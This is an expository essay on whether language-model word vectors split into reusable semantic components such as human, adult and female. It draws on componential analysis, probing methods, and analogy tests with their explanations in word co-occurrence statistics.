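# Whether learned representations of word meanings split into reusable components

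## Word meanings as bundles of parts, and words as vectors

Componential analysis is a method in linguistics that describes a word's meaning as a set of smaller parts, called semantic components, that other words share. "Woman" combines the components human, adult and female. "Girl" shares only human and female with "woman", and "mare" shares only adult and female.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict text. By the end of training, they represent each word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, rather than as a definition. Training may encode "female" in the vector for "woman" without anyone adding it by hand, and the same pattern may recur in the vectors for "girl", "mother" and "mare". Researchers can check this by doing arithmetic on a trained model's vectors. Whether word vectors share such parts is a new form of an old dispute about meaning,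 and most of the current positions come from that dispute.

### Tables, markers and distinguishers

Linguists usually write a componential analysis as a table. A plus means the word has the component, a minus means it has the opposite, and ± means it doesn't specify either.

| Word | human | adult | female |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | + | + | − |
| woman | + | + | + |
| boy | + | − | − |
| girl | + | − | + |
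| child | + | − | ± |
| mare | − | + | + |

The table is appealing because a handful of columns can sort a large vocabulary. "Man" and "woman" differ in one column, and "boy" and "girl" differ in the same one. But "mare", "ewe" and "hen" all get the same row, so a full account of "mare" needs something more to identify the animal as a horse.

Katz and Fodor (1963), in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory*, turned this practice into a formal theory. They reasoned that speakers can understand new sentences, so they must know both what words mean and how to combine them. In the dictionary half of the theory, each sense of a word is a path through a tree of labels. The labels include semantic markers, written in round brackets, for the parts of meaning that are systematic across the language, and distinguishers, written in square brackets, for what is peculiar to the one word. "Bachelor" has four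 paths. Two run through (Human) and (Male), one to a man who has never married and the other to a young knight who serves under another knight's standard. The third runs through (Human) alone to the holder of a first degree, and the fourth runs through (Animal) and (Male) to a young fur seal without a mate in the breeding season.

(Male) is a marker because it distinguishes many pairs of words. If a theory merged (Male) and (Female), "aunt" and "uncle" would become synonyms, and so would "cow" and "bull" and every other pair that differs only in sex. Dropping the fur seal's distinguisher would affect only one sense of one word. The components that researchers look for in language models correspond to the markers, but Katz and Fodor never claimed that a word's meaning consists entirely of markers.

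They also treated the list of markers as open to revision. Their first entry for "bachelor" put the knight's youth in the distinguisher. But speakers do not find "The old bachelor finally died" ambiguous between an unmarried man and a knight, and the theory can account for this only if (Young) is a marker, so that "old" rules out the knight reading. They therefore made it a marker. They were prepared to keep adding markers as long as the gain in explanation justified the added complexity, and they thought a mechanical procedure for finding the best dictionary was impossible in practice. Whoever draws up the list therefore has a fair amount of freedom.

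### What the parts were meant to explain

The classical view is appealing partly because it explains judgements that speakers can make without checking facts about the world. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, give the example that "Smith is a bachelor" implies that Smith is a man, while "Smith is a weight-lifter" does not, even if Smith happens to be a man. On the classical view, the first inference is safe because man is part of the meaning of "bachelor".

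Contradiction works the same way. "My aunt is an infant" is unusual but possible, because "aunt" doesn't specify age, while "My spinster aunt is an infant" is a contradiction, because "spinster" includes the component (Adult). In a redundant phrase such as "unmarried bachelor" or "female woman", the modifier adds nothing to the noun; Katz and Fodor's rule for combining meanings deletes from the modifier whatever the noun already contains. They held that speakers' reactions to such cases could confirm or disconfirm the analysis.

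Laurence and Margolis distinguish two models of what it means for a concept to have structure, and the distinction becomes important once vectors replace dictionary entries. On the Containment Model, a concept's parts are literally in it, just as nobody can think of dropping the accordion without the concept of an accordion occurring in the thought. On the Inferential Model, a concept only stands in a privileged relation to other concepts, so a person can think of red without thinking of colour, provided they are ready to infer "coloured" from "red". Both models explain why that inference seems safe. In a language model, the vector for "woman" might contain something for female, or the model might work out female from "woman" later in its processing, when the text requires it, and the model's behaviour will often be the same in both cases.

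### The case against definitions

In its strong form, the classical view holds that the parts of a word's meaning add up to a definition, a set of conditions that are true of everything the word applies to and of nothing else. "Bachelor" is a favourite example because it fits this view so well. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) granted that "bachelor" has an explicit definition but observed that the overwhelming majority of general names have none.

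Even an easy verb like "paint" is hard to define. Laurence and Margolis retell Fodor's attempt, which takes the noun "paint" as given. The first definition is that to paint something is to cover it with paint. But a paint factory that explodes and covers a crowd has not painted the crowd, so the definition must require an agent. Someone who kicks over a bucket of paint and covers their shoes has not painted them either, so the agent must act intentionally. Yet Michelangelo intentionally covered the Sistine ceiling with paint, and he was painting a picture on the ceiling rather than painting the ceiling, so the definition needs further revision.

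Fodor had by then turned against the theory that he had helped to write. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, collects his later objections. Few definitions have succeeded beyond "bachelor" and "vixen". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had argued that nobody can separate truths of meaning from truths of fact without going in a circle, and definitions need that separation. Fodor also doubted that what remains of "red" without colour is a possible meaning at all. And psychologists have found little sign that children grasp the basic meanings first and assemble the complex ones from them. (Such a sign would look like Eve Clark's proposal of 1973, on which a child starts with "brother" as male and not adult, and adds sibling later.)

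The best-known experimental evidence comes from Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980), in *Against definitions*. If "kill" means "cause to die", then "John killed Mary" has a hidden second clause, in which Mary is the subject of "die" and has no direct grammatical tie to John. "John hit Mary" has no such clause, so speakers who rate how closely "John" and "Mary" are related in each sentence should give the "killed" sentence a lower rating. The ratings showed no detectable difference, although the same method detected other contrasts, such as between wanting an apple and eating an apple.

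Pitt (1999) replies in *In defense of definitions* that, by the experimenters' own account, those other contrasts do not come from hidden parts of words. The contrasts show that the rating method detects something, but not that it would detect a hidden part if there were one, so we learn very little from its failure to find one in "kill". I think this is right, and that it applies equally to a failed search for "adult" in a vector, since the search must first have worked on a case where the component is known to be present.

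A second reply defends the componential idea better. Pitt and Stringer (2012) both argue that definition and decomposition are different claims, so a word can have parts without having a definition. "Blue" plausibly contains coloured, yet nobody can state what to add to coloured to get blue. The failures to define "paint" and "knowledge" therefore do not refute the weaker claim that words have parts. This weaker claim also suits vectors, since a word's vector may contain a component for female that other words share, along with a great deal that no other word shares.

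### Atoms and networks

Fodor's alternative was atomism, which Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, describe as the view that having one concept never requires having any other. On this view, the concept "woman" has no parts. People who know what the word means generally believe that women are female, but that belief is about women and is not part of the concept.

Atomists hold that nearly all single-word concepts have no parts. If people learn a concept by putting together concepts they already have, they cannot learn one that has no parts. Fodor therefore accepted that nearly all single-word concepts are innate, including, famously, that of a carburetor. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, reject this conclusion and argue that concepts very likely do have internal computational structure. Pitt raises a different objection, that an atomist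 can write down a rule that takes "father" to "male" but cannot explain why "male father" is redundant.

Holists look for meaning in the relations between words, so for them the meaning of "woman" depends on its relations to "man", "girl", "lady" and the rest of the vocabulary. Grindrod defends this as the natural picture of language models, where words with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. Fodor and Ernest Lepore had objected that two words may be close together in one space and far apart in another. Grindrod replies that a word is represented similarly in two spaces to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both.

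### How a language model holds a word

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Woman" is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "spinster" may be two or three. For each token the model stores a static vector, which is the same in every sentence.

Word2vec, a small model from 2013, consists of little more than static vectors, typically of around 300 numbers each. In one version, the network predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the words around it, and training adjusts the vectors slightly after each error. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Linguists had long supposed that such words also have similar meanings, an idea called the distributional hypothesis.

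Nearly all of today's large models are transformers. A transformer starts from static vectors and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position by itself. Both steps add their output to the vector already there. Leaving aside details such as how the model marks word order, the vector at a position after *L* layers is

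*x*(*L*) = *x*(0) + [*a*(1) + *m*(1)] + … + [*a*(*L*) + *m*(*L*)]

where *x*(0) is the static vector, and *a* and *m* are the additions from attention and from the feed-forward step. The result is a contextual vector. Grindrod imagines the effect on "lion" in a sentence about a toy lion: ferocious and large might go, and cuddly might come in.

A transformer represents "woman" with a different vector at each layer and position, so a component could be missing from the word's static vector and present six layers later. Models that generate text from left to right compute each vector only from the text up to that point, so in "female woman" the vector at "woman" can carry information from "female", but not the reverse.

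The idea that connects these vectors with the old tables is the linear representation hypothesis, on which a property corresponds to a direction in the space. If *f* is a direction of length one for female, then the dot product *v*·*f* measures how far a vector *v* extends along it, and adding a multiple of *f* to *v* should make the word more female and leave the rest alone. The well-known early evidence is that in Word2vec

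king − man + woman ≈ queen

or, rearranged, that the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the step from "king" to "queen". Grindrod notes that the pattern extended to other pairs such as "boy" and "girl". A direction differs from a column in the table in one respect: the plus or minus has become a number of any size. That suits "tall" rather better than it suits "married".

A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and a model has to represent far more properties than that. Models apparently do this by using more directions than dimensions and letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, if a flat plane has three directions 120 degrees apart, a vector of length one along any of them gives a reading of −0.5 on the other two, even though neither of those properties is present. In thousands of dimensions the overlaps can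 be far smaller, and they do little harm if only a few properties are active at once. But because of them, a single number in the vector seldom corresponds to a recognisable property, and a weak reading for "female" may come from something unrelated. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, are one attempt to separate the overlapping properties.

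### Why a trained model makes the dispute testable

The evidence from people that word meanings have parts was always indirect, coming from ratings, reaction times and the order in which children learn words. In a model, a researcher can read every number, subtract one word's vector from another's, or change a vector along one direction and run the rest of the network on the result. If "woman" and "mare" share a component for female, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" should resemble the difference between those for "stallion" and "mare", and a change along that direction should affect both words in the same way. If word meanings have no parts, there is no particular reason to expect either result.

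Holism is harder to test in this way. The distances between all the words in a space determine how the points are arranged, up to rotation, reflection and shifting, so they also determine whether the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "boy" to "girl". A holist can therefore accept shared components as one of the patterns in the network of relations. An atomist can accept the parallel steps too, since a direction in a model might reflect what people commonly say about women rather than what "woman" means. Grindrod is therefore cautious about drawing conclusions about human language, and asks only which picture of meaning the models embody.

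Being able to split a vector into parts also doesn't show that the parts carry meaning, because any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. Grindrod compares this to printing each English word on a sheet of paper and cutting the sheets into ten columns. Many of the strips will be interchangeable between words, but none of them will be a piece of meaning. A semantic component has to recur in the words that share the meaning, and the model has to use it.

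A language model's success at predicting text does not show that it splits word meanings into reusable components. A model that continues "The mare lowered" with "her head" has somehow represented the mare's sex. It may use one component shared by "woman", "girl" and "mare", or a separate link from each word to "her", and both arrangements can give the same probabilities. Prediction forces some agreement only in the final vector, from which a transformer computes its next-token scores linearly. All final vectors that favour "her" over "his" must therefore fall on the same side along one direction. Measuring only these vectors would reveal what looks like a component for female, but it might only be preparation for the next pronoun.

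## Stating the hypothesis and choosing the words

The claim that "woman" decomposes into human, adult and female inside a language model can mean any of four things, some considerably stronger than others. Evidence for the weaker ones is much easier to find.

| Claim | What it says about female | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A classifier can tell from the vectors which words are female | On new words, no classifier does better than one with scrambled labels |
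| Shared | One direction carries female in "woman", "girl" and "mare" alike | A direction learned from words for people fails on horses, although one learned from horses works on them |
| Additive | The vector for "woman" is close to a sum of parts for human, adult and female, with little remainder | The sum predicts a left-out word no better than scrambled parts do, or leaves most of the vector unexplained |
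| Used | The model draws on the female part separately from the others | A change along the direction has no effect on the model's behaviour, or alters age and species along with sex |

An additive vector has shared directions, and a shared direction makes the property readable, so if "female" isn't readable, the shared and additive claims also fail. Whether a model uses a direction is a separate question. It could rely on one that accounts for only a small part of the vector, and only an experiment that changes the vector can show that it does.

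### Why readability is too weak

Researchers test readability with a probe, a classifier trained to predict a property from a model's vectors. A linear probe consists of a direction *w* and a threshold *b*, and labels a word female when the word's vector *v* satisfies *v*·*w* > *b*.

This test is nearly impossible to fail with a short list of words. In a space of seven or more dimensions, a flat boundary can divide eight points in all 256 possible ways, unless the points are arranged unusually. A linear probe can therefore be trained to sort "man", "woman", "boy", "girl", "stallion", "mare", "colt" and "filly" perfectly by sex, or by whether they contain the letter "l".

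Testing the probe on words outside its training set helps show whether it has memorised the words it was trained on. Hewitt and Liang proposed another check in 2019, a control task that gives each word a random but consistent label. If the probe learns those labels as well as the real ones, it has probably memorised the words.

Even a probe that passes both checks may be detecting information that the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a model had given the wrong answer, a probe on its final layer recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, or 37 times chance.

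*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a similar gap within a single probe. The experiment split a true/false probe for the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into the latents of a sparse autoencoder, then switched off different groups of them. Switching off latents that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases. Switching off an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6%, and random ones in 1%.

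Conversely, a failed probe is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a property. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, swapping some middle-layer vectors changed the count, although probes recovered little about the count from those vectors.

Correlated properties cause a further problem. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, point out that a probe for grammatical category may really be recognising individual words, since most words belong to one category. A probe for female could likewise be picking up family or clothing. Their remedy is to run the prediction backwards, from a list of known properties to the vector, and to measure

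unexplained variance = (squared error of the prediction) / (total squared variation of the vectors)

Researchers can rebuild the vectors from a list of properties, then drop one property and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. In a speech model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still read speech sounds from the top layers, yet dropping those sounds from the list barely affected how well the remaining properties rebuilt the vectors. This method comes much closer to testing the additive claim, though it still can't show whether the model uses a property.

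### Taking "coloured" out of "red"

Fodor's doubt about "red" is a problem for the additive claim. If a meaning is a bundle of parts, removing one part should leave another meaning. Removing unmarried from "bachelor" leaves man, but removing coloured from "red" leaves something that, in Fodor's words as quoted by Grindrod, "doesn't seem to be a possible meaning". It would have to pick out the red things and nothing else, and since those are all coloured already, the part coloured would add nothing. Fodor thought the pattern was common. For example, "dog" implies animal, but the only meaning that could be added to animal to get dog seems to be dog itself.

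Philosophers call red a determinate of the determinable colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* contrasts this with the relation between species and genus, where the narrower property is the broader one plus something independent of it. The encyclopedia's earlier entry, *Determinates vs. Determinables*, traces the terms to the logician W. E. Johnson in 1921 and notes that, on the ordinary understanding, only redness itself distinguishes red from other colours.

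"Woman" is one of the easy words to split into components. Removing "female" leaves "adult human" and removing "adult" leaves "female human", both of which make sense. Splitting "woman" successfully is therefore no reason to expect success with "red" or "dog", and a general claim about word meanings requires testing both easy and hard words.

In a vector space, the subtraction is always possible. Subtracting the average of the colour-word vectors from the vector for "red" gives another vector, which is naturally read as a position relative to the other colours, just as "three miles north" is relative to a starting point. That isn't a meaning by itself, but colour words can still share a component. Fodor's problem is serious for someone who needs every part to be a concept, but much less so for someone who claims only that words share directions. Grindrod leaves the problem open and adds that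 it is hard to say what "king" would mean with its royal part at half strength.

Researchers can test a version of this problem by subtracting a property and checking whether it is still readable. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Everyone Was Right*, on grammar rather than meaning. They took words such as "walk" that occur as both noun and verb, removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, and then trained probes on one word at a time. The probes still told noun uses from verb uses with accuracy 0.94 in Pythia 1.4B and 0.90 in a model of similar size trained on far less text (chance is 0.50). Some of this may come from neighbouring words, since "the" tends to precede nouns and "to" tends to precede verbs, but a control for the preceding context accounted for only 21% and 11% of the word-specific part in those two models. If sex behaves as grammar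 does here, "mare" will still be recognisably female after the shared female direction is removed.

### What a large remainder means

A large remainder refutes the additive claim only for the list of components under test. The remainder may contain a component missing from that list, an interaction between components, or sampling noise. It will certainly contain things peculiar to the word, which Katz and Fodor expected and put in their distinguishers. With only one word for each combination of species, age and sex, nobody can separate an interaction from these peculiarities. For example, "filly" may depart from the sum because young, female and horse combine in a special way, or because the word appears mostly in racing news.

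Components can still be important when the remainder is large. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) found that the direction from negative to positive sentiment accounts for between 2.4% and 6.7% of the variation in four sentence-embedding models, although linear probes detect sentiment well in such models. A direction for female could account for a similarly small share.

A remainder concentrated in a few directions would suggest a missing component. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) checked for this in image models after subtracting parts for the known attributes of the pictures. The remainder was spread over many directions with none dominant, and the paper concludes that it has no structure. That inference would be risky for words, because eight words with eight unrelated peculiarities would leave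 a similarly spread remainder.

Even a genuine interaction may not come from the language. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages with no built-in interaction. Networks with a standard nonlinear step still developed a small one, which the measure detected in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. So a test of the additive claim should require only that the interaction be small.

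A small remainder can also mislead, because with as many components as words, every vector can be rebuilt exactly. Testing the components on words that were not used to estimate them guards against this. *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding* (2023) predicted the Word2vec vectors of 278 words, building each from a root and a suffix estimated on the other words. The real roots and suffixes predicted the vectors far better than randomly reassigned ones. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) applied leave-one-out prediction to word, sentence and graph vectors, and found that sums of components generalise to new combinations of attributes but fail consistently in some cases.

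### Eight words and their traps

The smallest useful set of words crosses species, age and sex completely.

| | adult male | adult female | young male | young female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human | man | woman | boy | girl |
| horse | stallion | mare | colt | filly |

The table is balanced. Two of the four female words are adult and two are human, so knowing a word's sex doesn't help predict its age or species. In a random sample of nouns, most words for females would refer to people, and a "female" direction learned from them could easily be partly a "human" direction.

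The species contrast is much cruder than the other two. People and horses differ in speech, clothing, ownership and whether they are ridden, and nothing in the table separates these differences from being human. Adding chickens (cock, hen, cockerel, pullet) would help, but it would also add more rare words. Word frequency is a bigger problem. Words for people are far more common than words for horses, so a direction that only tracks frequency will look like a component for "human".

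Individual words bring their own trouble:

- "Man" also means people in general, so its vector may be less male than that of "boy".
- "Colt" is also a make of gun, and with a capital letter part of a football team's name.
- "Filly" is rare, and a tokenizer may split it into pieces such as "f" and "illy", in which case the model has no static vector for the word.
- "Stallion" implies a horse kept uncastrated for breeding, so it is narrower than "adult male horse".
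- Speakers often call adult women "girls", which weakens the contrast in age.

The problem with "man" may be more general. *ICA Lens* (2026) split the static vectors of the model Qwen 3.5 2B into statistically distinctive components and labelled the components afterwards. "Queen" and "actress" both had a strong component labelled "Woman, Female". The leading components of "king" and "actor" did not include a corresponding male one, though "father" had one. If male is often the default, "man" and "woman" differ in whether a female component is present, rather than having opposite values on one scale, and the plus and minus signs in the traditional table are misleading.

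Eight words can illustrate the hypothesis but are too few to test it properly. A direction learned from the words for people can be tested on only two pairs of words for horses, and by chance it would put the female on the correct side of the male in both pairs one time in four. A serious test needs dozens of pairs, and the researcher should fix the list before looking at any vectors, because afterwards they could always find a reason to exclude a word like "colt".

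### Where to get a longer list

Kinship terms are the traditional source of test words. "Father", "mother", "uncle", "aunt", "son" and "daughter" cross sex with generation and line of descent, they are common, and most are single tokens. But they describe relations, so "adult" doesn't apply cleanly. A daughter can be any age, and an uncle may be younger than his nephew. Kinship terms also carry extra meaning, some more than others. In the *ICA Lens* analysis, "mother" had a component for birth and pregnancy as well as one for female.

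WordNet is a large English database that links each sense of a word to more general ones, as in mare, horse, animal. It covers tens of thousands of nouns and separates the two senses of "colt". But it organizes nouns by kind, so it is best suited to testing whether the meaning of "horse" contains "animal", which is Fodor's difficult case. It often gives sex and age only in the written definitions.

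HowNet is closer to what Katz and Fodor had in mind. Its compilers described the senses of Chinese and English words with a closed list of roughly two thousand basic units, called sememes. HowNet therefore supplies both candidate components and the words that should share them. It is also a theory of meaning, so a match would show that a model agrees with HowNet's compilers, but not that the sememes are basic.

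Psychologists instead ask ordinary people for the features of word meanings. *Investigating Inner Properties of Multimodal Representation and Semantic Compositionality* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes two sets of these features. The McRae norms list 2,526 features, such as "is fast", for 541 words. For the set by Binder and colleagues, raters scored 535 concepts from 0 to 6 on attributes grouped under 14 properties, including vision, emotion and social. Binder's group took the properties from functional divisions of the brain, because the features of classical componential theories are themselves complex concepts. The feature "adult", for example, depends on some notion of maturity.

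Norms also show how much plausible-looking components overlap. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared people's ratings of 301 words on 28 scales, such as fast to slow and excited to calm, with directions in the vectors of Gemma-3-12B. The human ratings largely reduced to three broad dimensions, and the model's directions to a similar, though not identical, small space, so the 28 scales are not 28 separate components.

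For the question about "woman" and "mare", it is probably best to take the pairs from kinship terms and animal names and use WordNet to check the senses. HowNet and the norms can then provide outside evidence about whether the chosen components are the right ones. Whatever the source, the comparison needs a randomly scrambled baseline. *Compositional Fusion* compared the true match between WordNet and Word2vec with a hundred random ones, and a few lines of code can do the same with sex labels.

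### Turning a word into a vector

A static vector is the simplest choice, but it mixes everything associated with the token. In *ICA Lens*, "queen" had a component for the letter Q as well as one for female, and "king" had one for K. The static vector for "colt" likewise mixes the horse and the gun. If the nearest neighbours of "colt" are "revolver" and "rifle", or those of "mare" are words with similar spellings, the static vectors are unsuitable.

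With a contextual vector, the surrounding sentence can clarify which sense of a word is meant, but it can also reveal the feature being tested. In a model that reads in both directions, even a "her" later in the sentence will reveal gender. The usual solution is to put every word in the same position in a neutral frame, such as "There was a ___ by the gate". No frame suits people and horses equally well, so it is worth trying several and checking that the distances between the words stay roughly the same.

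Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, made this kind of comparison with LLaMA3-70B. They avoided ambiguous words by giving the model descriptions, such as one of a round, glowing object in the night sky, and having it supply the word. With one worked example in the prompt, the similarities among the concepts correlated at 0.80 with those under 120 examples. With 24 examples the correlation was 0.97, so the frame mattered, but less as examples were added. Their method would be a poor choice for the eight words, because the description of "mare" would be "adult female horse", and the experimenter would then find in the vector the components they had typed into the prompt.

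The alternative to a fixed frame is to average a word's vectors over many natural sentences. Houghton and colleagues found that 56% to 72% of the variation in a token's vector at the deepest layer was specific to its context, while the difference between noun and verb accounted for only 1% to 3%. They required at least ten uses of each word as a noun and ten as a verb. An average over ten uses still contains a tenth of the context variation, or about 6% to 7% of the total, which is more than the noun-verb difference accounts for. They therefore split the uses into two halves, estimated each component separately in each half, and counted only what appeared in both, treating the rest as noise.

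When a word was split into several tokens, they used the vector at the last token, by which point a left-to-right model has processed the whole word. Hardly any of their words needed this. "Filly" might, and any result that uses it should still hold when it is removed.

The choice of layer can change the result. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) cites work by Vulić and colleagues that found knowledge about individual words mostly in the lower layers. In Houghton's models, the interaction between word and grammatical class made up less than 1% of the structure at the embedding layer and between 5% and 24% at the deepest layer, so the same model looks almost perfectly additive at the bottom and much less so at the top. The low value at the embedding layer is expected because "walk" has the same static vector as a noun and as a verb. The last layers may show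 a pronoun rather than a meaning. Researchers should report every layer. If they must choose one, they should use words outside the test set to do so, because the best of 24 layers on eight words will look good by chance.

Centring means subtracting an average vector, so that what all the words have in common doesn't make them look alike. The average cancels in "woman" minus "man", but centring matters for the additive claim, which needs a starting point to add the parts to. Subtracting the average of the eight words also removes the components animate, mammal and noun, which all eight share, so no analysis of the centred vectors can find them.

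A few dimensions in a transformer often have far larger values and variance than the others, and can dominate any measure of similarity. Houghton and colleagues divided each dimension by its standard deviation and reported results with and without this rescaling. In Pythia 1.4B, the share of the word-specific part lying along the noun–verb direction was 0.0055 with rescaling and 0.0234 without it, while the size of the interaction hardly changed (0.242 against 0.238). In their BabyLM models, rescaling changed almost nothing. A finding that holds only with rescaling, or only without it, is probably about those few dimensions rather than the words. Rescaling also changes which differences look large to the researcher, but not how much each one affects the model's later layers, which were trained on the original vectors.

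## Testing named components with word pairs and crossed designs

The simplest way to look for a named component is to subtract one word's vector from another's. If the additive claim is right, everything that "woman" and "man" share cancels in woman − man, leaving a difference vector that contains the step from male to female plus whatever is peculiar to either word. A single pair can't separate the step from the peculiarities. But the step should stay the same from pair to pair while the peculiarities vary, so researchers measure how nearly parallel woman − man, girl − boy and mare − stallion are.

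### The analogy test and its critics

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, who had developed Word2vec, turned this comparison into a test. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program computes king − man + woman and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The idea that the four words in an analogy form a parallelogram is older than Word2vec. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) credit it to cognitive scientists and report that it fits people's judgements better for some relations than for others.

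The standard quiz has 19,544 questions in 14 categories. The largest category, on capital cities, has 4,524 questions, while the one on male and female words has only 506, so a good overall score is weak evidence of a component for "female".

Correct answers to word analogies may not even be good evidence of parallel steps. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, applied the analogy formula to Word2vec vectors and allowed any word in the vocabulary as an answer. In 93% of cases, the nearest word was the one the step had started from ("king" in "king" − "man" + "woman"). In another 5%, it was the word corresponding to "woman". Researchers had been getting "queen" because their programs excluded the three input words.

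With those words excluded, the method got 60% of the questions right. Linzen then left out the step and returned the nearest neighbour of "king". This got about 24% right overall and 70% right for plurals, since "bananas" is already close to "banana". For plurals, moving in the opposite direction still gave the right answer 45% of the time. Reversing the questions cut accuracy on the better-known capitals from 90% (from capital to country) to 53% (from country to capital), though it should make no difference if the step is consistent.

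The full method still beat these shortcuts in every category, so the steps contribute something. But the score mixes several things, which Fournier and Dunbar (2021) list in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*. A program can score well because the steps are parallel, because the two words in each pair are close together, or because words like "king", "queen" and "prince" occupy a different region from words like "man", "woman" and "child". They credit Rogers and colleagues (2017), among others, with demonstrating this problem.

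*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) therefore proposed two scores that directly measure the difference vectors between paired words. The first, offset concentration, measures how closely all the difference vectors for a relation point the same way. They can do so simply because country names fill one region and capitals another, which would make the step from "France" to "Beijing" roughly parallel to the step from "China" to "Paris". The second score, pairing consistency, therefore compares the difference vectors of correct pairs with those of mismatched pairs.

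Both scores matter for "female". If all the female words lie to one side of the male ones, that supports a shared direction. Under the additive claim, man → woman and stallion → mare should also be closer to parallel than man → mare and stallion → woman, because age and species cancel only in the correct pairs. Fournier and Dunbar report that, for word relations in general, correct pairs are only weakly more parallel than mismatched ones, and the difference vectors of correct pairs are typically closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

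### Why parallelograms appear at all

Nobody trains word vectors to form parallelograms. Word2vec learns only from which words occur near which others, so any explanation has to start there. The useful quantity is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ *p*(*w*, *c*) / ( *p*(*w*) *p*(*c*) ) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a word *w* and a context word *c* is positive when they occur together more often than chance predicts, and negative when they do so less often. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that Word2vec's training pushes the dot product of a word's vector and a context word's vector towards their PMI, shifted by a constant. If the PMI values form parallelograms, the vectors should approximately do so too.

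Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, derive the parallelograms from paraphrase. In their sense, two sets of words paraphrase each other if the same context words tend to appear around both. They first ask how much more likely a context word *c* becomes when "king" and "woman" are both nearby:

log [ *p*(*c* | king, woman) / *p*(*c*) ] = PMI(king, *c*) + PMI(woman, *c*) + dependence error

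The dependence error is zero if "king" and "woman" occur independently of each other, both in general and near *c*. The same equation holds for "man" and "queen". If {man, queen} paraphrases {king, woman}, the left-hand sides of the two equations are almost equal for every *c*. Leaving out the dependence errors, which may partly cancel, this gives

PMI(queen, *c*) ≈ PMI(king, *c*) − PMI(man, *c*) + PMI(woman, *c*)

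which is the analogy. The algebra is sound, and the open question is whether the errors are small in real text. Fournier and Dunbar checked this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word pairs that the argument needs, such as "king" with "woman", ever occurred together within a window of five words. Word2vec trained with the same window nevertheless did as well on analogies as expected.

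For the pairs that did occur together, they ranked about 100 million possible paraphrases by closeness. If paraphrase explained the analogies, {man, queen} should rank near the top of the list for {king, woman}, but the correct partners typically ranked in the millions. Allen and Hospedales had assumed a corpus large enough for all the necessary pairs to occur, which isn't quite the case here. But the vectors form parallelograms without such a corpus, so paraphrase seems an unlikely cause.

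Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, give an explanation that is much closer to componential analysis. They start from a table of plus and minus signs. Each word is a list of binary attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not, and each attribute affects the word's company independently of the others. The rate at which words *i* and *j* occur together, relative to chance, is then a product with one factor for each attribute:

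*P*(*i*, *j*) / [ *P*(*i*) *P*(*j*) ] = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*_d

where each factor depends only on whether *i* and *j* have a plus or a minus for that attribute. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and sums give parallelograms.

A made-up example shows why the logarithm matters. Suppose being female makes a word 4 times as likely to occur near "gown", and being royal makes it 3 times as likely. If "man" scores 1, then "woman" scores 4, "king" 3 and "queen" 12. On these raw scores, king − man + woman is 6, half the score for "queen". On the logarithms, it is log 3 − log 1 + log 4 = log 12, which matches "queen". The choice of scale alone makes the raw scores look as if being both royal and female added a special bonus.

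The full model behaves the same way. With *d* attributes, the matrix of logarithms has at most *d* + 1 independent dimensions, all determined by single attributes, and every analogy holds exactly. The raw matrix has further dimensions for products of attributes, such as royal-and-female. Vectors built from it can form good parallelograms when they have few dimensions, but the parallelograms break down as dimensions for these products are added. On Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, vectors built from the logarithms also did better than those built from the raw values.

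Two of their robustness checks concern word meanings. English has no word for most combinations of attributes, such as a royal young female horse, so they randomly deleted about 85% of the words from a model with 4,096 combinations and added noise. The analogies still held. They also erased the direct co-occurrences within the tested pairs, such as "king" with "queen", from the Wikipedia counts, and accuracy barely fell. The parallelogram must therefore come mostly from the other words that each word in a pair occurs with.

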